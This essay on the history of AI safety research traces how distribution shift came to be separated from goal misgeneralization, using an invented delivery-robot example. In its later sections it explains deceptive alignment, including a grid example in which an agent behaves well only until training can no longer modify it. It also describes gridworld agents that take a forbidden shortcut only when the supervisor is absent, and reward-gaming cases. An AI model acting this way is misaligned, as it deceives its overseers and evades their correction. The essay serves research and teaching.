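# From distribution shift to goal misgeneralization: how AI safety research came to name a separate problem

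## Training, deployment and distribution shift

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the situations in which a machine-learning system was trained and those it meets in use. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with preventing AI systems from causing unintended harm, listed it in 2016 as one of several robustness problems. Between 2018 and 2022, a group of them singled out cases where a system stays competent under the shift but pursues the wrong goal, which they eventually called goal misgeneralization. Whether this is a separate problem depends on some basic facts about how training works.

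### From training data to deployment

Machine learning produces software from examples, whereas ordinary programming uses hand-written instructions. Engineers start with a model, now usually a neural network, whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure then changes the weights step by step to improve a score the engineers have chosen. They call the score a loss if it measures error and training lowers it, or a reward if it measures success and training raises it.

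The examples come from some source, and the usual mathematical treatment describes that source as a probability distribution, P: every situation that might turn up, together with how often it does. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, set out the standard case. A model f takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns an answer, such as the name of the object in it. Training searches for a model with low *risk*, which is the average loss over P:

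R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P.

Here X is the input, Y is the correct answer and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. Engineers keep a random set of examples out of training and score the model on them. A good score is evidence that the model will do well on future inputs, but only if those inputs also come from P.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers pre-train today's general-purpose models on billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio, refine them through post-training, then integrate them into products and release them. After release, the models meet requests and circumstances that their training data did not include. An input unlike the training data is called *out-of-distribution*, or OOD. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) observe that in many applications developers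 cannot feasibly collect training data with the same distribution as the inputs the system will meet, so some shift is normal.

Distribution shift can cause large losses in performance. D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty copies of a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, whose average accuracy fell from 75.9% on held-out photographs to 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of them. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a robustness benchmark for robot manipulation, reports tests of seventeen control systems whose success rates under familiar conditions ranged from 63.8% to 98.5%. When the testers changed such things as the objects' positions, the camera or the wording of the instruction before the robot began, the systems' average success rates ranged from 33.9% to 71.2%. Figures like these don't distinguish between kinds of failure, so a robot arm that jerks about uselessly gets the same score of zero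 as one that smoothly picks up the wrong object.

### Reinforcement learning, policy and reward

Much of the later argument concerns *reinforcement learning*, the form of training in which a system learns by acting. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe its parts. An *agent*, say a robot, acts in an *environment*. At each step it observes the state of the environment, x, takes an action, u, and receives a number, the *reward*, R(x, u). The rule by which it picks actions is its *policy*, written π(u | x), which gives the probability of each action in each state. Nobody supplies the correct action. The agent tries things, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected sum of rewards,

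E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Developers of language models use the same method in post-training when they reward desirable outputs and penalize undesirable ones.

An agent's training distribution consists of the situations it encounters during training, which depend partly on its own actions. For example, a robot that always turns left sees only what lies to the left. Langosco and colleagues treat a change in either what the agent observes or how the environment responds to its actions as a distribution shift.

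When Gammelli and colleagues write that the reward signal defines the agent's goal, they fairly describe what the engineers are asking for. But the finished policy is a mapping from states to actions, and it need not include any representation of the reward. Reward made some actions more probable in some states during training, but it did not directly determine what the policy does in states that never came up.

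### Why training data leave behavior elsewhere open

A model that fails outside its training distribution may still have learned a rule that fits the training data perfectly, but other rules would have fitted just as well. D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline *underspecified* when it can return many different models with equally good held-out scores.

Their simplest case is an epidemic forecast with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average duration of an infection D. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 per day with D = 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does β = 0.7 with D = 2. Under the standard equations, however, infections peak at about 30% of the population with the first pair and less than 5% with the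 second. D'Amour and colleagues show pairs of values that fit the early data identically but predict peaks orders of magnitude apart. The pair that the fitting procedure returned depended on its starting value of D.

The same problem occurs on a larger scale in neural networks. The fifty ResNet-50 models differed only in their random seed, an arbitrary number that fixes chance elements of training such as the starting weights. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on pixelated ones, and a model's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. This spread is the direct evidence of underspecification. The much larger drop in accuracy, from 75.9% to 19.7%, is harder to interpret because it was common to all fifty models, which shared an architecture and a training method and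 may also have learned the same wrong rule.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar fault, in which the training data favor the wrong rule. As an example of the familiar fault, they cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink carried information that the picture of the skin might lack, so a model that didn't use it would have scored worse in training. Under underspecification, a model with the right rule would score as well as any other, but the pipeline may still return a model with a different rule.

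In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) state this point mathematically. They consider two candidate rules that typically differ by ε over the training range, and n observations with random noise of size σ. For any test that uses only those observations, including held-out scoring, there is at least one rule that the test correctly identifies with probability at most Φ(√n·ε / 2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If √n·ε/σ is 0.1, this limit is 52%, barely better than chance. If the rules agree exactly on the training range, ε is zero and the limit is 50% however many observations there are, so only data from outside the range can help distinguish them.

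They also trained a small network to reproduce a sine wave between −π and π. A certain polynomial stays within about 1% of the wave over this range but diverges outside it. The network's error was 0.3% inside the range and 155.9% between π and 3π. An otherwise identical network given sin x and cos x instead of x had an error of 0.3% in both ranges. The data had no noise, so they were in principle enough to distinguish the wave from the polynomial. Outside the training range, the network given x followed neither and levelled off, as such networks tend to do when extending a curve.

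Tendencies of this kind are called *inductive biases*. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined such a bias in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples, as quoted in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025). *Exactness at Inference* (2026) lists sources of inductive bias in a neural network: the architecture, any symmetries that the designers built in, the tendencies of the optimization method, the scale of the starting weights and the rule for when to stop training. None of these comes from the data, and engineers often choose them for convenience.

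An inductive bias may have little visible effect until the distribution shifts. *Attention Function as an Intrinsic Inductive Bias* (2026) compared five versions of a small language model that differed only in a mathematical function inside some of their attention heads, the components that relate one word to another. The choice of function made little difference on text like the training data but a large and uneven difference on unfamiliar text. Engineers can also add a bias on purpose. Christie, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning*, trained robots to copy demonstrations and added a penalty that favors consistent responses to the same disturbance in similar situations, so that, for example, moving a stray banana does not change how the robot closes a coffee machine. Across three tasks on a real robot arm, average success rose from 18% to 57%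 without additional data.

### An invented example: the delivery robot

Suppose a company trains a delivery robot by reinforcement learning in forty office buildings. The robot starts at the street entrance with a parcel. It receives a reward of 1 when it sets the parcel down at the mail-room counter, and 0 otherwise. In every building the counter is right beside the lift, so a robot heading for either one stops at the same spot.

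"Go to the mail room" and "go to the lift" are then different policies that produce the same movements and earn the same reward on every trip. This is the case in which ε is zero. Ten million more deliveries in those buildings would not distinguish them. Testing on five held-out buildings would not either if the mail rooms there are also beside the lift, because both policies would get a perfect score.

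What the robot learns therefore depends on its inductive biases. Lift doors are broad, metallic and similar across buildings, while mail rooms vary in their signs, counters and clutter. A network that most readily learns simple, constant visual features may well end up navigating by the lift. Researchers call the lift a *proxy*, something that accompanies the intended goal in training but may not do so elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues expect that the proxies agents learn will usually be easier to learn than the intended goal.

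The company then installs the robot in a forty-first building, where the lift is in the lobby and the mail room is at the far end of a corridor. A robot with the lift policy crosses the lobby, steers around people and furniture, sets the parcel down by the lift doors, and earns 0. A robot that got lost on the unfamiliar floor tiles and circled the entrance until its battery ran out would also earn 0. The two failures differ because the first robot still navigates well but takes the parcel to the wrong place.

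Real robots sometimes behave much like this. In the *LIBERO-Pro2.0* experiments, when researchers moved the target object from its usual place, high-scoring systems still moved toward the location common in training. When they removed the object, the systems carried out the grasp anyway. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* cautions that these observations alone do not show that memorization is the cause. The cause matters for the comparison because an arm that replays a stored movement resembles the delivery robot less than one that can find its way around new obstacles to the old location.

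### A wrong objective, or a right one badly generalized

The delivery robot's designers chose a sensible reward. If they had instead rewarded the robot whenever its tray became empty, a robot that tipped every parcel out at the entrance would have scored perfectly, and training in more buildings would not have fixed the problem. The research agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes a wrong objective from a failure to learn a correct one. A wrong formal objective leads to harm even with perfect learning and infinite data. With a correct objective, things can still go wrong because of too little or poorly chosen training data, or because the model was too limited to express the right behavior.

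One way to tell the cases apart is to score the bad behavior with the training reward. Tipping the parcel out at the entrance earns 1, so the objective was at fault. Leaving it by the lift in the forty-first building earns 0, so the objective was right and the policy generalized badly. This works only if the reward has a definite value in the new building, which it does not always have. If the company had registered deliveries in training with a sensor always fixed to the wall by the lift, people could reasonably disagree about what the objective had been.

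In the plain version of the story, the reward was right and the robot kept its skills, but the parcel ended up in the wrong place. This could be the old problem of distribution shift, in which the training data fit several rules and training produced the wrong one. Or a machine that competently pursues the wrong goal could be a new kind of problem that needs its own name and line of research.

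## Distribution shift in the safety agendas of 2016 and 2017

The AI safety agendas of 2016 and 2017 had no separate name for competent pursuit of the wrong goal. They grouped together the ways a trained system can fail in unfamiliar surroundings, so a robot that wrongly takes parcels to the lift would have counted as the same kind of failure as one that gets lost. In 2016, researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published one agenda, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of very advanced AI, published another. The AI company DeepMind added a set of test environments in 2017.

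### Three sources of accidents

In the first agenda, Amodei and colleagues addressed accidents, in which a designer has a task in mind but the resulting system does something harmful and unexpected. They sorted accidents by where in the design process things went wrong.

The designer may have written down the wrong objective. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) uses an office cleaning robot as its running example. If the robot's reward depends on seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision.

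Alternatively, the designer may know the right objective, or at least be able to judge individual cases by it, but lack the resources to do so often. A person could spend several hours inspecting a cleaned office, but not after every training attempt, so the robot must learn from a few careful inspections and extrapolate to other cases. Amodei and colleagues call this problem *scalable oversight* and warn that it can lead to "bad extrapolations from limited samples".

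The third source, a correct objective that the system fails to learn properly, is the most relevant here. Amodei and colleagues place two of their five research problems under it: safe exploration, which concerns harm done while a system is still trying things out, and robustness to distributional shift.

They describe the third source as one where the objective would lead to correct behavior "were the system to have perfect beliefs". This wording places the fault in the system's beliefs about the world, and it does not obviously cover a trained system that pursues some other objective. Their examples fit the wording, since more accurate beliefs would plausibly have prevented the harm in each one. A robot that has learned to clean factory floors uses the same harsh materials in an office, or meets a pet for the first time and tries to wash it with soap. An agent running a power grid overloads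 it because it wrongly but confidently perceives a shortage in one region.

It is less clear that accurate beliefs would help the delivery robot that learned to head for the lift. With a perfect map of the forty-first building, it would still head for the lift and get there sooner. The wording covers this robot only if "beliefs" include beliefs about which outcomes earn reward, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning might not contain any such beliefs.

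### Performing well, and knowing when not to trust the model

In their detailed treatment of distribution shift, Amodei and colleagues consider a model that trains on inputs from one distribution, p₀, and then receives inputs from a second distribution, p\*, that may differ from the first. Developers typically have many labeled examples from p₀ and few or none from p\*. The model should often perform well on p\*, and it should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or request human help.

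The second aim came partly from experience. Some of the group had trained speech recognizers on clean recordings and seen them make confident mistakes on noisy ones. A safety check that relies on a learned model, such as one that judges whether a route is clear, can fail in the same way, without warning and just when the system needs it.

One family of remedies begins with the *covariate shift* assumption:

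p₀(y | x) = p\*(y | x).

The mix of inputs x changes, but the right answer y for each input stays the same. If developers can also model how common each input is under both distributions, they can use *importance weighting*, which weights each training example by p\*(x)/p₀(x). They can then use the weighted examples to estimate performance on p\* and to retrain the model.

For example, suppose 90% of the delivery robot's training trips took place in small buildings, where it failed 2% of the time, and 10% in large buildings, where it failed 20% of the time. Its overall failure rate in training was 3.8%. A new customer's trips are split evenly between small and large buildings. The weights are therefore 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for small buildings and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for large ones. The weighted failure rate is 11%, which is the rate the customer will see.

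A second customer has 40% of its trips in small buildings and 40% in large ones, all with the mail room beside the lift as before. The other 20% are in buildings where the two are far apart. No training trips took place in such buildings, so p₀ is zero and the ratio is undefined. The remaining trips have weights of 0.44 and 4, and together they contribute 8.8 percentage points to the estimated failure rate. A robot that heads for the lift will also fail on every trip in the new buildings, for a true failure rate of 28.8%. A robot that heads for the mail room, and has no trouble in the new buildings, will fail 8.8% of the time. Importance weighting gives an estimate of 8.8% for both. Retraining on the weighted trips would not favor the second robot either, because the two policies have the same loss on every training trip.

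The covariate shift assumption holds in this example, because the mail room is the right destination in every building. But the training data includes no case in which the two policies would act differently.

Even a few such examples might not be enough. If one training trip in 10,000 had been to a building of the new kind, its weight would be 0.2/0.0001, or 2,000. About 90% of samples of a thousand trips would contain no such trip and would miss the problem. A sample with one would put the lift robot's failure rate above 200%. The estimate is right on average but useless in practice. Amodei and colleagues note that, in general, the variance of these estimates is very large, or even infinite, unless p₀ and p\* are close. They also worry that nobody can test the covariate shift assumption without labels from p\*, so a safety method that relies on it may fail without warning.

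### Remedies that assume less

Amodei and colleagues also consider *partially specified models*, which make assumptions about some aspects of the data and leave the others open. Their example is a linear relationship,

y = ⟨w\*, x⟩ + v, with E[v | x] = 0,

where w\* is a list of coefficients and v is noise. The only assumption about the noise is that it averages zero for every input. This is enough for the data to determine w\*, and the same coefficients remain the best predictor, in terms of squared error, even if the distribution of x changes.

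However, this works only if the inputs vary enough in training. If x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training example, the data determine only the sum of their coefficients. This is the same difficulty as with the lift and the mail room.

Another proposal, *unsupervised risk estimation*, aims only to estimate how often the model is wrong, rather than to make correct predictions, using unlabeled inputs from p\*. This could work even under a very large shift, because the method would only need to report that the risk is high. It requires assumptions about the errors, such as that some of them are independent. Suppose two classifiers answer a yes-or-no question and each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the other. They will disagree on 18% of inputs, and someone who sees only the disagreements can calculate the error rate, provided each classifier is right more often than not. But two delivery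 robots that had both learned to head for the lift would agree on every trip in the forty-first building, so their estimated error rate would be zero.

Training on several distributions addresses the problem more directly, in the hope that a model that does well on all of them will also do well on a new one, as one of the group had found in speech recognition. The delivery robot would benefit if at least one training building had its mail room away from the lift. But developers who do not know which coincidences their data contain may not think to include such a building, so Amodei and colleagues recommend stress tests on distributions very different from those used in training.

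Finally, a system that detects an unfamiliar situation could ask a person for help. Amodei and colleagues note that it may be unclear what to ask, and that there may be no time to wait for an answer. An agent can sometimes gather the information itself, for example by moving closer to someone it cannot hear well. All of this depends on the system detecting that something is unfamiliar. It might fail to do so in the forty-first building, where the lobby, the lift and the corridor might each look ordinary and only their arrangement might be new.

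### Ambiguous training data

In MIRI's agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues set out eight research topics. The first, *inductive ambiguity identification*, is the task of building systems that detect when their training data leave the answer to a new case seriously underdetermined, and then alert someone. Taylor and colleagues consider human values too complex to write down, so systems will have to learn them from examples, which makes it important to detect when the examples do not settle the question.

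They illustrate the problem with what they call a classic parable. The US army builds a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and the network performs so well with so little data that the researchers grow suspicious. They discover that all the Soviet tanks were photographed on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to judge brightness.

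The events in the tank parable probably never happened, according to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an investigation of the story. Taylor and colleagues took it from a 1992 text by Dreyfus and Dreyfus. As quoted in *Detecting Tanks*, that text calls the story a "legend", in which the network distinguishes woods with tanks from woods without them. Taylor and colleagues also pass on a similar account from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich about his own laboratory. Staff had prepared microscope slides of different types of bugs on different days, and a classifier learned to identify the bugs from the size of the bubbles in the slides.

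Taylor and colleagues want a classifier that can recognize that its data contain no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask for clarification. One existing approach, *active learning*, keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data and requests labels that would eliminate some of them. For example, the correct label for a photograph of an American tank in sunshine would rule out the brightness hypothesis.

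In a stricter version, KWIK ("Knows What It Knows") learning, the learner answers only when all its remaining plausible hypotheses agree, and otherwise outputs a special symbol, ⊥, to request a label. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, based on a 2016 talk, describes this as a game. For each new input, the learner either estimates the probability that a person would apply a given label, such as "cat", or outputs ⊥ and sees how the person labels the input. It loses if an estimate is off by more than a fixed amount ε, and it can output ⊥ only a limited number of times. A learner can avoid losing with high probability if the set of hypotheses is small and finite, or if it consists of linear rules with few dimensions.

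If the delivery robot used a KWIK learner, it would stop in the lobby of the forty-first building, because "go to the lift" and "go to the mail room" now require different movements. A person could then resolve the ambiguity with one answer. This improves on importance weighting, which cannot help when the crucial case is absent from training. However, efficient KWIK methods exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, and their guarantees require that one hypothesis in the set be correct. An ordinary neural network learns one rule rather than maintaining such a set, and Taylor and colleagues observe that it tends to be overconfident in that rule.

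Taylor and colleagues regard their topic as very similar to robustness to distributional change in the other 2016 agenda, writing that "the underlying technical challenge is the same". The difference they mention is that Amodei and colleagues treat scalable oversight as a separate problem, while they count it as inductive ambiguity when the training data are insufficient to specify the correct reward function. Accordingly, the two hypotheses in their tank example are that the user cares about the type of tank or about brightness. On this reading, the ambiguity concerns the user's wishes, so a system could perceive every tank perfectly and still be wrong about what the user wants.

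### The lava world

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents eight safety problems as simple games on grids of at most ten by ten cells. In each game, the agent is rewarded according to a reward function, R, while a hidden performance function, R\*, measures how well it does what the designers want. Leike and colleagues call the game a *specification* problem if the two functions differ and a *robustness* problem if they are identical. In robustness problems, which include distribution shift, the agent's difficulty is to earn the reward despite some complication.

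Leike and colleagues test for it in the *lava world*, where the agent must cross a bridge over a lake of lava to reach a goal cell. The agent loses 1 point at every step and gains 50 for reaching the goal, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. In the test version, the bridge is one cell higher or lower than in training. They chose not to train the agents on many different lava worlds, because the test would then have required little generalization.

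They trained two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps each. In the test world, Rainbow scored −72.5 on average and A2C scored −78.5. An agent that reaches the goal in ten steps scores about 40, and one that never moves scores −100. The agents behaved erratically. Some ran straight at the lava, and others kept bumping into the same wall until time ran out.

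These appear to be failures of competence. An agent that runs into the lava where the bridge used to be could be accurately repeating a memorized route, but there is no way to tell in the lava world, because only the bridge moves and there is no second destination that an agent could skillfully reach by mistake.

The set's specification problems do include competent failures. In the *absent supervisor* game, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut if a supervisor is present and nothing otherwise. The designers want it to take the long way in either case. Both algorithms learned to use the shortcut only when the supervisor was away. Leike and colleagues introduce the game with the worry that a capable agent could "fake" its way through tests and behave differently once deployed, which sounds much like a problem of generalization. But in the game, the supervisor is absent in half of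 the training episodes, so the agent meets nothing new. It fails because the reward does not penalize the shortcut every time.

DeepMind soon extended this scheme. In September 2018, Vika (2018), in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*, announced a first post by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini that divided safety problems into specification, robustness and *assurance*. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, summarize the division. Specification problems are gaps between the intended goal and the goal that the agent's observed behavior optimizes. Robustness problems arise when a disturbance leads to unsafe behavior, as when a robot vacuum breaks a vase because it has never seen one and does not understand that it is fragile. Assurance concerns whether people can understand the system and keep control of it.

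By these definitions the lift robot is both a specification problem, because its behavior optimizes something other than the intended goal, and a robustness problem, because it goes wrong only in a new building. Ecoffet and colleagues chose robustness for a similar case, the human appetites that served our ancestors well and now contribute to obesity. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explain specification in terms of three levels: the *ideal* specification is what the designers want, the *design* specification is the objective they implement, and the *revealed* specification is what the system does in use. The lift robot fits this scheme, with a mismatch only between the design and revealed specifications. But in their main real-world examples, such as an Amazon hiring tool that learned to imitate the company's past decisions, the problem starts with the objective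 the designers chose.

### How much of the later problem was already there

The agendas of 2016 already described the main cause of what was later called goal misgeneralization, which is that several goals can fit the same training data equally well. Taylor and colleagues come close to describing the problem itself when they discuss systems that learn human goals. They doubt anyone could be confident that such a system had learned our true goals rather than "a superficially similar set of goals" that diverges from ours in cases nobody has discovered yet.

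They also give an example of a failure that would take considerable skill. People train a system to put food in a room, using a camera, a scale and a human observer to judge whether it has succeeded. The training data do not distinguish between delivering a sandwich and delivering a fake that has the right weight and looks convincing from every angle the camera and observer can see. The example does not give enough detail to tell whether delivering the fake shows a wrong objective or bad generalization. If the sensors continue to issue the reward, the fake earns it in full, so the objective was wrong. If the system instead learned its goal from accurate labels on real objects, the objective was fine and the system generalized badly.

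Amodei and colleagues raise some of the same ideas when they discuss scalable oversight. A cleaning robot whose real reward is a detailed human evaluation might learn to rely on a sign of success that is easier to check, such as the absence of visible dirt. They say that the robot would need to learn when such proxies are valid, which the lift robot fails to do. But they treat the proxy as a useful way to reduce supervision, and they do not connect it with their discussion of distribution shift.

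None of these researchers classified failures by whether the system remained competent. Amodei and colleagues separated failures that a system recognizes from those it does not, but this is a different distinction, since a lost robot can be just as confident as one on its way to the lift. The scores in the lava world do not separate competent from incompetent failures either.

The omission affected which problems researchers thought were urgent. Leike and colleagues suggest prioritizing specification problems over robustness problems, because robustness problems tend to correct themselves. They reason that an agent that becomes more robust will probably collect more reward, so it has an incentive to improve, whereas an agent with a faulty reward function has no incentive to fix it. This argument is reasonable for an agent that aims at reward and keeps falling into lava. It does not work for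 an agent that aims at the lift, which would have reason to get better at reaching lifts but not to change its destination. Their definition counts this as a robustness problem because the reward function is correct, even though the problem does not tend to correct itself. Researchers began to make this distinction in 2018, when they separated benign failures from malign ones.

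## Why competent failures were set apart, 2018 to 2019

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, distinguished benign from malign failures in his February 2018 essay "Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance". He wanted to know how developers could be confident that a powerful system would never fail catastrophically. Good average performance on the training distribution is not enough, because a system that fails only rarely, or only in new situations, might still do irreversible damage.

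### Benign and malign failures

In a *benign* failure, a system cannot handle a new situation and performs poorly. It may act erratically, or an attacker may exploit the weakness. In a *malign* failure, the system remains competent but uses its abilities to pursue a goal nobody intended. The delivery robot that circles the entrance until its battery runs out is an example of benign failure, while the one that takes the parcel to the lift is an example of malign failure, although it does little harm.

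Benign failures can still be serious. Christiano compares them to security vulnerabilities and accepts that, like human incompetence, they could contribute to an existential catastrophe when the stakes are high. But a confused system does not systematically act against human interests, whereas malign failures consistently favor whatever goals AI systems pursue when they fail.

Christiano also made the split because it made the problem look more tractable. Preventing every malign failure might be feasible, while preventing every benign one seemed neither possible nor necessary. A malign failure requires intelligence, and training develops intelligence only in the parts of a model that affect its results in training. Any part that a model uses to misbehave competently must therefore already be active on the training data, where researchers with good enough tools could look for it. For example,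 the part of the delivery robot that steers toward lifts is active on every training trip. A benign failure, by contrast, might come from a part that training hardly affected.

Christiano admitted that the line between incompetence and malign failure is not always clear. Suppose a system predicts a person's preferences and then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies its prediction. A slightly wrong prediction is ordinary incompetence, but the search will tend to find strategies that exploit the error, and these could harm the person as systematically as a malign failure would. Christiano hoped the distinction would be sharper for *corrigible* systems, which help people stay in control of them, but called this hope highly speculative.

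### How a trained model could have its own objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, June 2019) proposed a way in which a trained model could come to have an unintended goal. It defines an *optimizer* as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because its designer did the searching and the cap does none.

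By this definition, a training procedure is an optimizer, because it searches through possible settings of a network's weights. Hubinger and colleagues call it the *base optimizer* and its reward or loss the *base objective*. The network it produces may be only a collection of useful habits, or it may also do some searching itself, for example by predicting where several routes lead and choosing the one it ranks highest. They call a network that searches a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word proposed as the opposite of "meta", and they call the standard it uses to rank its options its *mesa-objective*. "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network and does not imply a smaller agent inside it.

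Hubinger and colleagues summarize the relationship in two lines, on the simplifying assumption that the mesa-optimizer finds the best policy for its own objective:

θ\* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where

π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

Here θ stands for the network's weights and π_θ for its policy. In the first line, training selects the weights whose policy scores best on the base objective, O_base. In the second, the network selects its policy by the mesa-objective, O_mesa. Training therefore affects the mesa-objective only through the behavior that objective produces. Once training ends, the base objective no longer influences what the network does.

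Hubinger and colleagues use *inner alignment* for the task of closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective, and *outer alignment* for closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intend.

They expect varied environments to favor mesa-optimizers, and illustrate this with a toy model. Suppose there are N kinds of situation, each requiring a different policy, and training can supply P bits of optimization, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidate policies. Training can use these bits to tune the network's response to each situation separately. Or it can spend f(x) of them on giving the network the ability to do x bits of searching for itself, in whatever situation it meets. Each situation then receives a total of

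(P − f(x))/N + x.

Suppose, for illustration, that P is 10,000 and f(x) is x². The best x is then N/2. With 10 kinds of situation, the network does 5 bits of searching, about 0.5% of the total for each situation. With 100 kinds, it does 50 bits, or 40%. Amodei and colleagues had recommended training on many distributions to address distribution shift. If Hubinger and colleagues' model is roughly right, such training also makes mesa-optimizers more likely, though they acknowledge that the model makes many questionable simplifications.

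A preference for simple models could have the same effect. A list of every turn in a long maze takes more space than a general method for solving mazes, so training that favors short descriptions might produce a maze-solver even if the training used only one maze.

### Pseudo-alignment and its types

A mesa-optimizer is *robustly aligned* if its objective agrees with the base objective across distributions, and *pseudo-aligned* if the two agree on the training data but not everywhere else. Hubinger and colleagues describe several ways pseudo-alignment can arise.

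In *proxy alignment*, the mesa-objective is a proxy for the base objective. For example, a cleaning robot might aim to sweep dusty floors as often as possible. This cleans the floors as a side effect, but the robot would scatter the dust and sweep it up again if it had the chance. Another robot might clean the floor in order to collect dust in its vacuum cleaner. It would stop cleaning if it found it could get more dust from the soil in a potted plant. More generally, one thing may serve both objectives, as driving to the same spot did for the delivery robot in training.

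In *approximate alignment*, the network cannot represent the base objective exactly, so its own objective differs slightly. In *suboptimality alignment*, the network behaves well because of a mistake or limitation. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence, and which wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. The robot will stop cleaning if its understanding of the world improves, so an increase in competence causes the failure.

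The most worrying possibility that "Risks from Learned Optimization" discusses is *deceptive alignment*, a form of proxy alignment in which the system pursues the base objective only to avoid modification. In the paper's example, an agent runs five times on a small grid, and training can change it only after the first two runs. The base objective rewards reaching corner A, but the agent aims to reach corner B in as many of the five runs as possible. If it goes to B straight away, training will change its objective and it will reach B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it will reach B three times. To plan this way, the agent needs an objective that extends beyond a single run, some knowledge of how training works, and an expectation that training will end.

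Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons to expect pseudo-alignment. When many objectives fit the training data, most of them will be wrong on other data. Pursuing a proxy can also take less computation than pursuing the intended objective. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe slightly reduces its chance of reproducing twenty years later, while a child who dislikes pain can avoid stubbing its toe without that calculation.

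Even data that identify the right objective may not be enough to train an agent to pursue it. Suppose a lamp lights up ten seconds after an agent presses a button, and the agent earns a reward when the lamp lights. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, not the button. But training selects only on behavior, and an agent that aims to press the button behaves the same way as one that aims to light the lamp.

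These reasons do not all imply a higher overall risk. In a comment on *The Inner Alignment Problem* (2019), a forum version of part of the work, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote that conditions that favor simple heuristics should make mesa-optimizers less likely to arise, but should make any that do arise more likely to pursue a proxy. Hubinger agreed in general but expected exceptions.

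Hubinger and colleagues' central claim was that a system's "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not". For example, an agent trained in mazes with red doors might navigate skillfully toward other red objects. A mesa-optimizer can search for a good plan in an unfamiliar situation, but the situation won't necessarily correct the objective it uses to judge plans. They had no example of such a failure in a real mesa-optimizer. They wrote that current systems certainly did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, and described their own work as "still only speculative". They also still classed pseudo-alignment as one particular way to fail under distribution shift.

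### Two kinds of robustness

Vladimir Mikulik's *2-D Robustness* (August 2019) expressed the distinction more simply. Mikulik had worked on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, and this short note presented an idea that he and three of his co-authors had found useful but had not fitted into that paper. Researchers usually treat robustness as a single quantity, the degree to which a system keeps working outside its training distribution. Mikulik proposed two axes, roughly "capabilities" and "alignment". In a new situation, a system may break down, or it may competently achieve an objective other than the base objective. Mikulik matched these two outcomes to Christiano's benign and malign failures.

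Suppose the delivery company tests two robots in ten new buildings. The mail room is beside the lift in two of them, as in training, and elsewhere in the other eight. Robot A delivers its parcel in those two and stalls in the other eight. Robot B reaches the lift in all ten, but the lift is the right place in only two.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Trips completed to some destination | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
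| Completed trips that ended at the mail room | 2 of 2 | 2 of 10 |
| Parcels delivered correctly | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Both robots score 2 out of 10, so the score doesn't distinguish them. Better navigation might help Robot A, but it would not help Robot B, which already gets where it is going. Robot A's two successes also reveal little about its goal, because both happened in buildings where the lift and the mail room are together. If it stopped stalling, it might head for the lift too.

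Mikulik concluded that more robustness is not always better, since we might prefer some systems to become confused rather than competently pursue the wrong objective. For example, suppose that rescuing a stalled robot and its parcel costs $5, while a parcel left by the lift usually disappears and costs $100 to replace. Robot A's eight failures cost $40 and Robot B's cost $800. A third robot also heads for the lift, but stalls in four of the eight buildings where that is the wrong place, so its failures cost $420. If engineers improve its navigation until it never stalls, it will still score 2 out of 10, but its failures will cost $800. Stalling could be the more expensive failure, however, if a stalled robot might block a fire exit.

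The two axes are harder to measure outside an invented example, and Mikulik conceded that the framework did not yet have "an obvious way to ground its two axes in measurable quantities". Calculating the overall score requires only the base objective, but filling in the first row of the table requires deciding what counts as a destination. For example, a robot that stops at a blank wall in eight buildings might be lost or might be heading for blank walls.

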